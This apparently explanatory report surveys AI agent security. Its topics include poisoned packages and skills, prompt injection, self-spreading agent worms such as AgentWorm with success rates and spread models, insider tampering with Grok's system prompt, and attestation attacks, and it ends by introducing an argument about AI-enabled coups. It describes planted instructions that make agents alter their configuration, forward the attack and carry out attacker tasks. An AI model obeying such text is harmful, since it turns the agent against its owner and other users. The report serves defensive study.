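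A malicious publisher can also produce an accurate provenance record. One of the Paperclip attacker's packages reached PyPI through the same kind of short-lived credential that Trusted Publishers relies on. The attacker's repository contained harmless-looking source code, but its workflow published a different file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. A careful user would have been able to trace the record to the wrong repository, whose name differed from the real one by a few letters, but someone who saw only that the package had a valid record would have been wrongly reassured.

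Attackers can also persuade users to bypass a security check. Apple's macOS marks downloaded files, and the mark normally prompts it to check that a program carries a recognised developer's signature. The ClawHavoc malware had no such signature, but users who followed the skill's instructions ran an installation script that removed the marks, so the check did not run. An agent with permission to run commands could make the same mistake without its owner noticing.

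Even widely used projects have been slow to adopt these measures. LiteLLM gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, yet it and telnyx started using Trusted Publishers, which is free, only after the attacks. US and allied security agencies issued joint guidance on AI supply chains that same month, March 2026, but following it is voluntary. A registry can do more by refusing uploads that don't meet its rules.

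Other precautions don't require anyone to judge the publisher. An organisation can pin its software by fixing the exact version and hash of each package, so that nothing changes until someone decides to update. PyPI also recommends waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing anything new. A three-day wait would have protected users from the altered versions of LiteLLM and telnyx and from both Paperclip packages on PyPI, all of which were caught within four hours, but not from the Paperclip skills, which stayed up for three weeks.

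A user who delays every update also delays repairs to known flaws. Some tools therefore exempt security fixes from the wait, and an attacker might exploit this by labelling a harmful release as a security fix. Waiting also only helps if somebody else finds the problem during those three days. People who had installed the new version of LiteLLM immediately were among those who raised the alarm. If everyone had waited, researchers scanning the registry would have had to find the problem, and they might have taken longer.

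Trail of Bits advises organisations to avoid public skill marketplaces for sensitive work and keep their own list of approved skills. One team then decides which skills hundreds or thousands of agents can install. The team can quickly remove a bad skill from all of them, but if it approves a skill like AIR's, every agent that uses the list is exposed.

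## Hijacking agents through what they read, and attacks that spread between them

An attacker can take control of an agent by getting it to read something the attacker has written, without altering its model or software. AIR's test skill did this with instructions on an outside web page. An email, a shared document or a message in a group chat can also carry a prompt injection. Usually this affects one agent during one task. The danger is much greater if the agent saves the instruction and passes it to other agents, which then do the same.

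### Why models follow instructions in the text they read

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page as a single sequence of tokens. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that all of this text influences what the model writes next, wherever it came from. Developers train models to give more weight to the system prompt and the user than to other text, but this is only a learned tendency, and a well-worded message can overcome it. Training models to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work either, because people ask agents to follow the steps in a manual or deal with the requests in their inbox, and agents must then often act on text their owners didn't write.

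Gizmodo describes a test in which OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with a hidden instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent came across the email while drafting an out-of-office reply and sent the resignation, whereas a chatbot without access to the user's email account could only have written it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) links the growing risk to agents' access to data in other apps and their ability to act for the user.

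OpenAI thinks nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. The article, from late 2025, reports that targeted attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, succeeded over 30% of the time.

Developers try to lower such rates by attacking their own models and training them on the attacks that work. OpenAI's automated attacker tests each injection on a simulation of the agent and revises the wording based on the simulated response, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI later built GPT-Red, an AI hacker that it used to harden GPT-5.6 and considers too effective to release, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*.

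Google uses a second model to check whether the agent's planned actions match what the user wants. This model receives no outside content, so an instruction in an email can't influence it directly. The check should catch an agent trying to send a resignation letter the user didn't want, but it may miss a harmful step that looks like part of the task.

### How a passing instruction becomes permanent

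A prompt injection normally stops working when the conversation ends, but it lasts longer if the agent writes it into a file that it will read again. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenClaw makes this easy. On every turn, the program adds files containing the agent's operating instructions, personality and user profile to the model's context, and the agent can edit all of them. By default, OpenClaw also wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, so an attacker who gets one line into that checklist can have the agent read it 48 times a day.

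Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. Other attacks failed, including a prompt injection broadcast to the agents. The agents rarely acted without a human prompting them, partly because scheduled tasks often failed to run. Until the developers fixed those faults, this would have slowed any attack that relied on the checklist.

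Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, looked for such weak points in three open-source agent frameworks, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. Their software traced how stored text reaches the model and found 31 files or other stores that an agent could write to and later read back. The contents of five go into the system prompt, and the contents of the other 26 go into the user's message.

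Models followed planted instructions more often when the instructions arrived in the user's message than in the system prompt, though Zha and Wang don't give the rates. They suggest that models treat the user's message as a direct request and much of the system prompt as background. Scheduled-task files arrive in the user's message, so an attacker may do better by planting instructions in one of them than in the file that defines the agent's identity.

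The agent may save the instruction and act on it weeks later, in a conversation that contains nothing suspicious. A filter that checks each conversation separately can easily miss the connection. The complaint-handling agent that learned to approve refunds without review had the same problem.

### AgentWorm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In 2024, an experiment called Morris II showed that a prompt injection could spread in a similar way among email assistants that store incoming messages and consult them when writing new ones. The attacker's email contained instructions that made an assistant copy them into the messages it sent. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker gained no lasting control, and that the spread stopped once the assistant no longer retrieved the email.

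AgentWorm, which Zhang and colleagues built to attack OpenClaw, does take lasting control. It spreads in three phases:

1. **Persistence:** an infected agent persuades another agent to add the attacker's instructions to its main configuration file.
2. **Execution:** OpenClaw loads this file whenever a new session starts, and the agent carries out the attacker's task.
3. **Propagation:** a second added rule makes the agent pass the instructions on when it replies or uses a tool in a shared channel.

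The researchers ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw with default settings, connected only by a simulated chat channel. An infected agent could send its target a link to the attacker's web page, recommend a malicious skill or paste the instructions straight into the chat. The attacker's task was to collect information about the machine, waste its computing power or fetch further instructions from a web address. The team tested every combination of route and task 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. The infected agent had up to three attempts per trial, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. A trial counted as a success only if all three phases worked.

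| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most reliable route of attack overall. GLM-5 resisted most attacks through web pages and direct messages, but followed the malicious skill 90% of the time. Skills normally come with setup steps, so a request to change the agent's configuration looks less suspicious there than in a stranger's message.

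Allowing up to three attempts instead of one also raised the attack's success rate, from 22% to 40% against Kimi-K2.5 and from 54% to 78% against DeepSeek-V3.2. A model that usually refuses may therefore offer little protection if an infected agent can ask again.

Kimi-K2.5 saved the worm's instructions in 65% of trials and passed them on in 55%, but it carried out the attacker's task in only 48% because it often refused to run the command after a restart. Zhang and colleagues call agents that spread the worm without carrying out its task "asymptomatic carriers", and their owners would have little reason to suspect anything.

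The worm succeeded in 69% of trials when its task was to collect information and 57% when its task was to fetch further instructions. With 750 trials for each task, that gap is far too large to be chance, so the figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that the choice of task makes no difference to the worm's success.

In each of another 90 trials, the team restarted an infected agent five times. The instructions stayed in the configuration file through every restart, and the agent carried them out after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. None of the agents noticed the change and removed it.

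The worm could travel through several agents in a row. The researchers followed 90 chains for up to five hops, and chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. A link or skill file stays the same however many agents pass it on, but each model rewrites a direct message a little, so the instructions gradually become vaguer and less commanding. Some chains were still going when the test ended, so five hops isn't an upper limit.

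An adapted version of the worm also worked on another framework, Hermes Agent, where it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans skills for suspicious commands and loads their full text only when the agent needs it. The scanner blocked the original worm every time but missed the reworded one.

Zha and Wang's worm spread between frameworks without adaptation. It passed through three agents in a row, and after the first message, scheduled tasks kept it going without human action. It also moved from an agent that could only handle files and messages to one that could run commands, which then did what the attacker wanted. Restricting the agents that deal with strangers therefore doesn't protect a more powerful agent that trusts their messages. Both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time,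 but both were already old in 2026.

Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs because busy channels contain many other messages and a person might notice one agent asking another to change its configuration. The experiment used models from the spring of 2026 or earlier.

### Newer models and shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested several newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, in a setting that is harder for an attacker. Each person has a private assistant, and the assistants never contact one another. Their only link is the documents that people exchange and ask their own assistants to read or write.

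To spread, the attack must get an assistant to save the attacker's instructions in its memory and later put them into a new document on an unrelated subject. Another person's assistant must then read that document and save the instructions too. In the main version, infected assistants also sent each new document to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions and returned the document. This avoided the gradual loss of meaning that limited AgentWorm's direct messages. It also gave the attacker copies of the documents, and 96% to 100% of infected assistants sent some documents to the server.

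The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and social groups, each with 3 to 12 people, and planted the instructions in one document. They ran each simulation twice per model. The attacker's goals ranged from instilling a false belief (that the user prefers Coca-Cola) to repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice.

| Model | Average share of assistants that adopted the goal | Runs that reached a second assistant in the chain | Runs that reached a fourth |
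|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The longest chains had eight hops.

The attack was more expensive to develop against stronger models. An AI agent needed 4,002 test runs to find wording that spread among assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped a similar search on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. By then, the attack was reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna had been about as resistant at a comparable stage, so a longer search might also have worked on Grok 4.6. A state or a well-funded criminal group could afford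 many thousands of runs.

The test favoured the attacker. The researchers developed the attack's wording separately for each model, and every assistant in a simulation used the same model. They also used OpenClaw, which by default doesn't check what an assistant saves to memory and lets it contact almost any public website. The results may not apply to commercial assistants with stricter controls.

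### How far a worm could spread

Zhang and colleagues estimated how AgentWorm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, the number active in April 2026 according to the project's own data. They used a standard model of infectious disease in which everyone is either infected or healthy, and those who recover can catch the disease again. It has three inputs for each cycle of contact between agents:

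- k, the number of other agents that each infected agent contacts
- a, the chance that a contact with a healthy agent infects it
- g, the chance that someone cleans up an infected agent

At first, nearly every contact is with a healthy agent, so each infected agent infects ka others per cycle. Infection therefore multiplies the number of infected agents by 1 + ka each cycle, and clean-up multiplies it by 1 − g. The equivalent continuous rates are ln(1 + ka) for infection and −ln(1 − g) for clean-up.

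As the worm spreads, more contacts are with agents that already have it. If I is the infected share, only a fraction 1 − I of contacts can cause a new infection, so the infected share changes at the rate

dI/dt = ln(1 + ka) · I · (1 − I) − [−ln(1 − g)] · I

The outbreak levels off when new infections and clean-up balance. Setting the rate to zero and solving for I gives the lasting infected share:

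I* = 1 − [−ln(1 − g)] / ln(1 + ka)

Kimi-K2.5 was the most resistant model in the AgentWorm trials, with a = 0.40. If each agent contacts five others per cycle (k = 5), ln(1 + ka) = ln 3, or about 1.10. If people clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, the clean-up rate is 0.051, and about 95% of agents stay infected. If they clean up half, the rate is 0.693, and about 37% stay infected.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that "cleanup frequency alone cannot prevent ecosystem-scale compromise". Their own formula contradicts this as a general claim. The lasting share falls to zero once the clean-up rate matches the infection rate, which happens when

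g = 1 − 1/(1 + ka)

With ka = 2, this is two thirds, because 100 infected agents infect 200 more, and cleaning up two thirds of the 300 leaves 100. If people clean up more than two thirds every cycle, the outbreak shrinks until it dies out.

The clean-up needed depends heavily on how many contacts the agents have:

| Chance of infection per contact | 1 contact per cycle | 2 contacts | 5 contacts |
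|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Kimi-K2.5) | 29% | 44% | 67% |
| 63% (average of the five models) | 39% | 56% | 76% |
| 84% (Minimax-M2.5) | 46% | 63% | 81% |

In Zhang and colleagues' graph, the worm dies out when each agent has one contact per cycle and people clean up half the infected agents. Their conclusion holds for the case they emphasise, where each agent has five contacts and people clean up at most half the infected agents, but they assumed the number of contacts rather than measuring it.

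They also don't say how long a cycle lasts, which determines whether owners could clean up infected agents fast enough. With ka = 2, the average infection must last less than about 0.9 of a cycle. Owners would have to find and clean an infected agent within about 27 minutes on average if a cycle lasts half an hour, or 22 hours if it lasts a day. Most would struggle to meet even the 22-hour deadline, since the worm shows few symptoms. Nobody reported the malicious Paperclip skills for three weeks.

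Several other assumptions affect the result:

- The success rates count only trials in which the agent carried out the attacker's task, although asymptomatic carriers also spread the worm. Kimi-K2.5 passed it on in 55% of trials. Using that figure raises the clean-up needed with five contacts from 67% to 73%.
- Infection rates in busy channels with human readers would probably be lower than in the test, which makes clean-up easier.
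- The model treats a cleaned agent as no safer than before. An owner who has just removed a worm might also change the settings that let it in.
- The web and skill versions rely on one web page or marketplace listing. Removing it would stop new infections by that route immediately, and even slow clean-up would then end the outbreak.

The model also assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggest that real contacts would be much less even. In the groups of 30, the number of infected assistants grew by about one every two time steps, instead of growing exponentially at first. Assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the attacker's goal 69% of the time when they read an infected document, but they didn't come across such documents often.

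More than half of the infected assistants did not infect any others, while the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. In one run, a single document accounted for 22 of the 30 infections over 41 time steps.

Defenders could therefore check the most widely shared documents and the best-connected agents first. But uneven contact makes an average value of k unreliable, because a few busy agents might keep a worm going even if most have too few contacts to sustain it. Owners would also have to clean the shared documents as well as the assistants, because an assistant whose owner has wiped its memory can pick up the same instructions again from an old file.

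### Isolation and other defences

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the agent's instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of rules on four of the five models, using rules that OpenClaw users had published. General advice to be careful lowered AgentWorm's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as information, not as instructions, lowered it to 53%. The strictest set also told the agent never to change its configuration because of a message, web page or skill, and the worm still succeeded 37% of the time. Once the worm's instructions are in the configuration file, the model reads them alongside the protective rules and often gives both the same authority.

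Controls outside the model don't depend on its judgement. OpenClaw can restrict which commands an agent runs, or run the agent's tools in a container, a closed environment separate from the rest of the machine. When the session ends, OpenClaw discards any changes the agent made inside the container, including any to its configuration file.

| Control | Saved the instructions | Carried out the attacker's task | Passed the instructions on |
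|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Isolation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the attacker's task but barely slowed the spread, because OpenClaw uses a separate tool to write files. Infected agents could still pass on the attack without carrying out the task, and they would start causing harm if their owners relaxed the restriction or the attacker chose a task that needed no commands. Isolation stopped the attack at its first phase.

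Hardly anyone seems to use isolation. Zhang and colleagues collected the OpenClaw configuration files they could find on GitHub in April 2026 and could read 82. None of them turned on isolation, and three of them restricted commands. Of the 36 files that were backups of people's own settings, 29 required a login to contact the agent, but a login doesn't stop AgentWorm, which arrives through channels the owner has already approved. People who publish their settings may be less careful than others, so the true rate of isolation could be higher. The researchers recommend turning isolation on by default.

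Safeguards can be inconvenient. One OpenClaw user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, and then weakened the control. Isolation also conflicts with what people want from a personal assistant, which has to keep notes to remember things and hand over the documents it writes. The main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* relies on those two abilities and on access to outside services, so isolation that protects the configuration file but leaves all three in place probably wouldn't stop it.

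*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a program that checks whether an instruction seems to come from someone other than the user before an AI assistant saves it to memory. The program caught all the infected memories from the paper's main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. An attacker who knew about the program might find wording that gets past it. Limiting assistants to a list of approved websites would cut them off from the attacker's server, so they would have to copy the malicious instructions from memory, which loses some of the meaning at each hop.

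Zha and Wang propose a stricter system. They found that turning off messaging stopped their worm from spreading but left the agent infected. Turning off file writing prevented lasting infection but not the spread. Doing both stopped the worm and left the agent unable to do its job. Their alternative keeps these abilities but controls the order in which an agent can use them. The software that runs the agent, not the model, enforces four rules:

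- The agent can't change its main configuration files.
- It can't reread a file that contains outside text while it has the power to take risky actions.
- After reading outside text, it can summarise or analyse it, but needs approval to send messages, run commands or change trusted files.
- Its long-term memory accepts only short entries in a fixed format, with no instructions for the future.

Zha and Wang prove that no worm of this kind can complete its cycle under these rules, provided the software checks every relevant read and action and never loses track of which text came from outside. The system blocked all the attacks they tried. They say that ordinary tasks still worked, but they didn't measure the inconvenience to users. An email assistant could become very inconvenient, since it reads messages from strangers all day and would need approval for almost every reply. If owners start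 approving replies without checking them, they lose much of the protection.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had found self-replicating prompt injections while training its models. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI had its automated attacker search for injections that make a model repeat them in its outgoing messages. In the simplest example, an email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole email, so the reply carried the same instruction to the next reader. This worked on GPT-5.4-mini. A more complicated version spread through Slack messages and worked on GPT-5.5, a stronger model.

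OpenAI had seen no such attack outside its training environments. *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026) reports that the company published the finding because the type of attack was new. OpenAI now includes these injections when training future models. Commentators quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) advise companies to limit which agents can write files or send messages.

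People have tried to hijack agents on public platforms. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, so each post had a large potential audience. The count covers attempts and doesn't measure how many agents obeyed the instructions or passed them on.

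Malware that uses AI is a separate threat from AgentWorm. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, reports that in June 2026 researchers presented a prototype computer worm that learns as it spreads. AgentWorm consists of instructions in ordinary language and relies on agents to follow them, so antivirus software that looks for harmful programs may not detect it.

The security writer Daniel Miessler thinks a prompt injection worm could be one of the first big AI attacks. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, from August 2026, he suggests that attackers may already be collecting email addresses and other ways to reach agents, and waiting until more people let AI read their messages. This is speculation, but attackers would have good reason to wait, because a worm released early would reach few agents and give developers time to block the method.

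## Central control: changing every copy from one place

A provider can change every copy of a hosted model almost at once, whereas a worm has to infect agents one at a time and fails on some of them. Anyone with the provider's access can make such a change, whether they broke in, work there or run the company. But central control also lets the provider repair a fault in every copy, so the risk depends heavily on how hard it is to make a change that nobody notices.

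### What a provider can change for everyone

A provider can change a hosted model for all its users in four main ways. It can edit the system prompt or replace the weights without changing the product's name. It can also decide who may use which version, or adjust its filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests and answers.

A company can use these controls to give different people different versions of the same model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with tight limits on help with hacking, but approved security specialists can apply for a version that refuses less, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI announced this arrangement, but a company could do something similar in secret, and users who compared their experiences might not realise that they had different versions.

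| Control | What a hidden change could do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Slant every answer on a subject | Staff reading the prompt, or users getting the model to repeat it |
| Weights | Add a bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty | A hash that doesn't match the recorded one, or unexpected test results |
| Filters | Suppress a subject, or let dangerous requests through | Users noticing new refusals, or staff testing the filters |
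| Access | Give a few people a version without safeguards | Usage records |

An outsider has the most steps to complete. They have to get into the company's network, gain permission to change the right files, get the change through the release process and hide the evidence. Changing the weights also requires a substitute model good enough that nobody notices the difference. Stealing an engineer's login details could accomplish the first two steps.

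An employee with the right access could edit the system prompt in minutes. The easiest way to change the weights might be to persuade colleagues to release a tampered model openly. If that model also scored higher on an important test, the company would have a good reason to adopt it.

Executives can order a change, waive the checks and decide who sees the records. They still need someone to make the change and keep quiet about it, unless AI agents can do the work. Executives have the authority to make some changes. A chief executive may be entitled to choose a chatbot's tone, for instance, but a hidden change is tampering if the company's rules, its contracts or the law don't let the executive make it alone.

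### The changes to Grok's system prompt

Grok is the best-documented case of someone inside a provider changing a chatbot for its users. In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok's system prompt, which they could read, had a new instruction to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk wasn't involved. He took the episode as a sign that the system was working, because users had been able to find the problem by reading the prompt.

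The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok's account on X began replying to unrelated questions by bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is little evidence. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes such replies to a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* journalist, documented the pattern that day, and other news outlets confirmed it.

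xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. According to the company's statement, quoted by VentureBeat, the person had got around its review process for prompt changes. xAI didn't name the person or explain how they did it. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's account of events inside the company that runs it is not evidence.

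xAI restored the old prompt and made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI initially kept the first promise quickly, and the prompts were on GitHub by 19 May. But outsiders could not confirm that Grok was using the published text, or check the new review process. The monitoring team, if xAI had set it up by then, did not prevent another failure in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model, which it said had been active for 16 hours.

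A subtler change to Grok in May would probably have lasted longer. Users found the February change, which was fairly subtle, by reading the prompt. They noticed the May change because its effects appeared in conversations that had nothing to do with South Africa. If someone had changed the weights so that Grok slanted its answers only when users asked about South Africa, the prompt would have looked normal and most users would have seen nothing odd.

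xAI may already have changed Grok's answers without changing its prompt. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI might have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way. The shift could also have been a side effect of an ordinary update, and outsiders can't tell which it was. When someone asked xAI to be open about these other controls as well, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

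A single instruction can have effects its author didn't intend. On 15 May, Grok's output cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The new prompt had reportedly told it to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives", and The Decoder suggested that Grok may have applied this instruction to other historical topics. But the prompt's wording comes from Grok itself, so this explanation is uncertain.

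### How cheaply AI can break into a network

Breaking into a well-defended company used to take a skilled team. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI could do much of this work for a few hundred dollars. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak route that its designers had planted for models to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

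| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its test networks before. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that a model first completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April. AISI says the new results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

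Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI turned off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This could have made the test easier or harder, because there was less to search but there were also fewer ways in.

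An intruder who had stolen an engineer's login details would start from a similar or better position inside an AI company. They would then have to avoid the company's security team, find the prompt or the weights and get a change released. AISI tested none of these steps, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could tamper with a rival's model. But money is no longer much of an obstacle, since a hundred attempts at the median cost would come to $16,800. The attacker's main worry would be that someone would notice one of the attempts.

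An attacker would also need a model without safeguards. OpenAI restricts access to its more permissive version, but open-weight models may eventually become as good at hacking. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. AISI found that the gap had since narrowed, but warned that this might not hold for the latest jumps in ability. If the gap stays under a year, anyone with enough computing power could run a model like GPT-6.2 Astra by late 2027. Providers can already use such models to look for weaknesses in their own networks and repair them before then.

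### Approval, logs and published prompts

Two-person approval is the simplest protection against a single dishonest employee or a stolen login. One person proposes a change, and a second person reads the exact changes and approves them. Both sign cryptographically, and the release software rejects anything without valid signatures from two different people. This works only if nobody can edit the running system directly. Someone got around xAI's review process in May 2025, so the company was apparently relying on people to follow the process or had left another route open.

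It also matters who picks the reviewer. Suppose one in 100 engineers would knowingly approve a bad change. If the company assigns reviewers at random, a plotter has a 1% chance of getting a willing one, and a reviewer who refuses may report the attempt. A plotter who can choose the reviewer needs to find only one willing colleague. Busy reviewers may also approve changes without reading them properly, and few employees will refuse a request from the chief executive.

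Logs record who changed what and when, but an intruder with enough access could delete the evidence. A tamper-evident log makes this visible by including the hash of each entry in the next one:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

H is the function that computes the hash. If someone alters entry 50, its hash and every later hash change. They could recompute those hashes to make the log consistent again, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor. The recomputed log would then not match the auditor's hash.

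This protects entries after someone writes them, but it doesn't make them true or complete. The release software should therefore refuse any change that it hasn't first recorded in the log. Someone also has to read the log. If a company discovers tampering months later, a reliable log can help it find the last clean version.

Publishing the system prompt lets far more people look for problems, as Grok's users did in February 2025. This works only if the published text is the text in use, and it doesn't cover the weights or the filters. To check the weights, a company can use the hash comparison that Banerjee and Aarne recommend, as long as the people who can replace the model can't edit the recorded hash. However, an intruder who controls the server can make it report the correct hash while it runs a different model.

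### Attestation and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Attestation deals with this problem by having the chip, not the server's ordinary software, report what is running. It usually works like this:

1. When the server starts, the chip computes the hash of the first program before running it. Each program then does the same for the next one.
2. The chip keeps these hashes where later programs can't overwrite them.
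3. It signs them with a private key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the request, encrypted so that only that server can read it.

The hash covers the system prompt and the weights only if the server includes them. If Grok had worked this way and its hash had covered the prompt, the edit of 14 May would have produced a hash that wasn't on the list.

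Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is the best-known use of attestation for AI. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes the software for each production release and records its hash in a public, tamper-evident log. A user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software in that log. Apple can still change the software, but it can't secretly run a version that researchers can't examine. Requests also pass through an outside company's relay, which hides the user's IP address and makes it hard to direct one person's requests to a particular server.

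Like a signature, attestation can't show that approved software is harmless. Apple also makes the phone that runs the check, so a corrupt leadership could weaken the check through a phone update, although researchers might notice. The problem is worse for a chatbot on a website, where the provider supplies both the page and the model, and the user has no independent software to run a check.

Physical attacks are another limit. In autumn 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, which used a homemade $50 device between a processor and its memory to defeat the protections on Intel and AMD server chips. Soon afterwards, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which works with newer memory and costs under $1,000. These chips encrypt the data they store in memory, but the same data in the same place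 always looks the same once encrypted. The TEE.fail team used these patterns to recover the private keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can produce a valid attestation that a machine is running approved software when it isn't. The team also showed that this undermines attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

Neither team attacked Apple's servers, which use Apple's own chips. Both attacks require someone to open the machine and attach a device, and Intel and AMD say their chips aren't designed to withstand that. A remote hacker can't do this and most employees never go near the servers, but the company that owns the data centre can do it easily, as can a government that takes control of the building. Attestation therefore protects much better against remote hackers and ordinary staff than against whoever controls the data centre.

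### What RAND's security levels cover

RAND, a US research organisation, published five security levels for model weights in 2024, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the last. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to the techniques and know-how that companies use to build their models.

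In this newer version, levels 1 and 2 are mostly standard good practice. At level 3, companies also run programmes to detect dishonest insiders, divide their networks into separate parts and check their suppliers. Level 3 gives meaningful protection against insiders and organised crime, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think leading companies could probably start on it now. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works, with isolated buildings shielded against leaking signals, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need government help to reach these levels.

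Both sets of levels are about theft. Banerjee and Aarne point out that there are no equivalent levels for integrity, so a company that reaches level 4 for its weights can't say how well they are protected against tampering. Some measures, such as limiting who has access and watching for dishonest insiders, help against both theft and tampering. Others, such as slowing the rate at which data can leave the network, help only against theft.

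Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary guidance that fills this gap. They also propose exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems while private security firms try to poison the companies' models. These exercises would give companies some evidence of how well their protections work, which written guidance alone can't provide.

RAND's security levels also assume that the organisation wants to protect its assets from somebody else. An insider-threat programme that reports to the chief executive is unlikely to stop the chief executive from tampering with the system.

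### The argument that leaders could use AI to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that this gap could eventually threaten governments. They are most worried about the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and think that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Their argument has five main steps:

1. AI will surpass the best human experts in skills that help people seize power, such as hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design.
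2. Today, even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.
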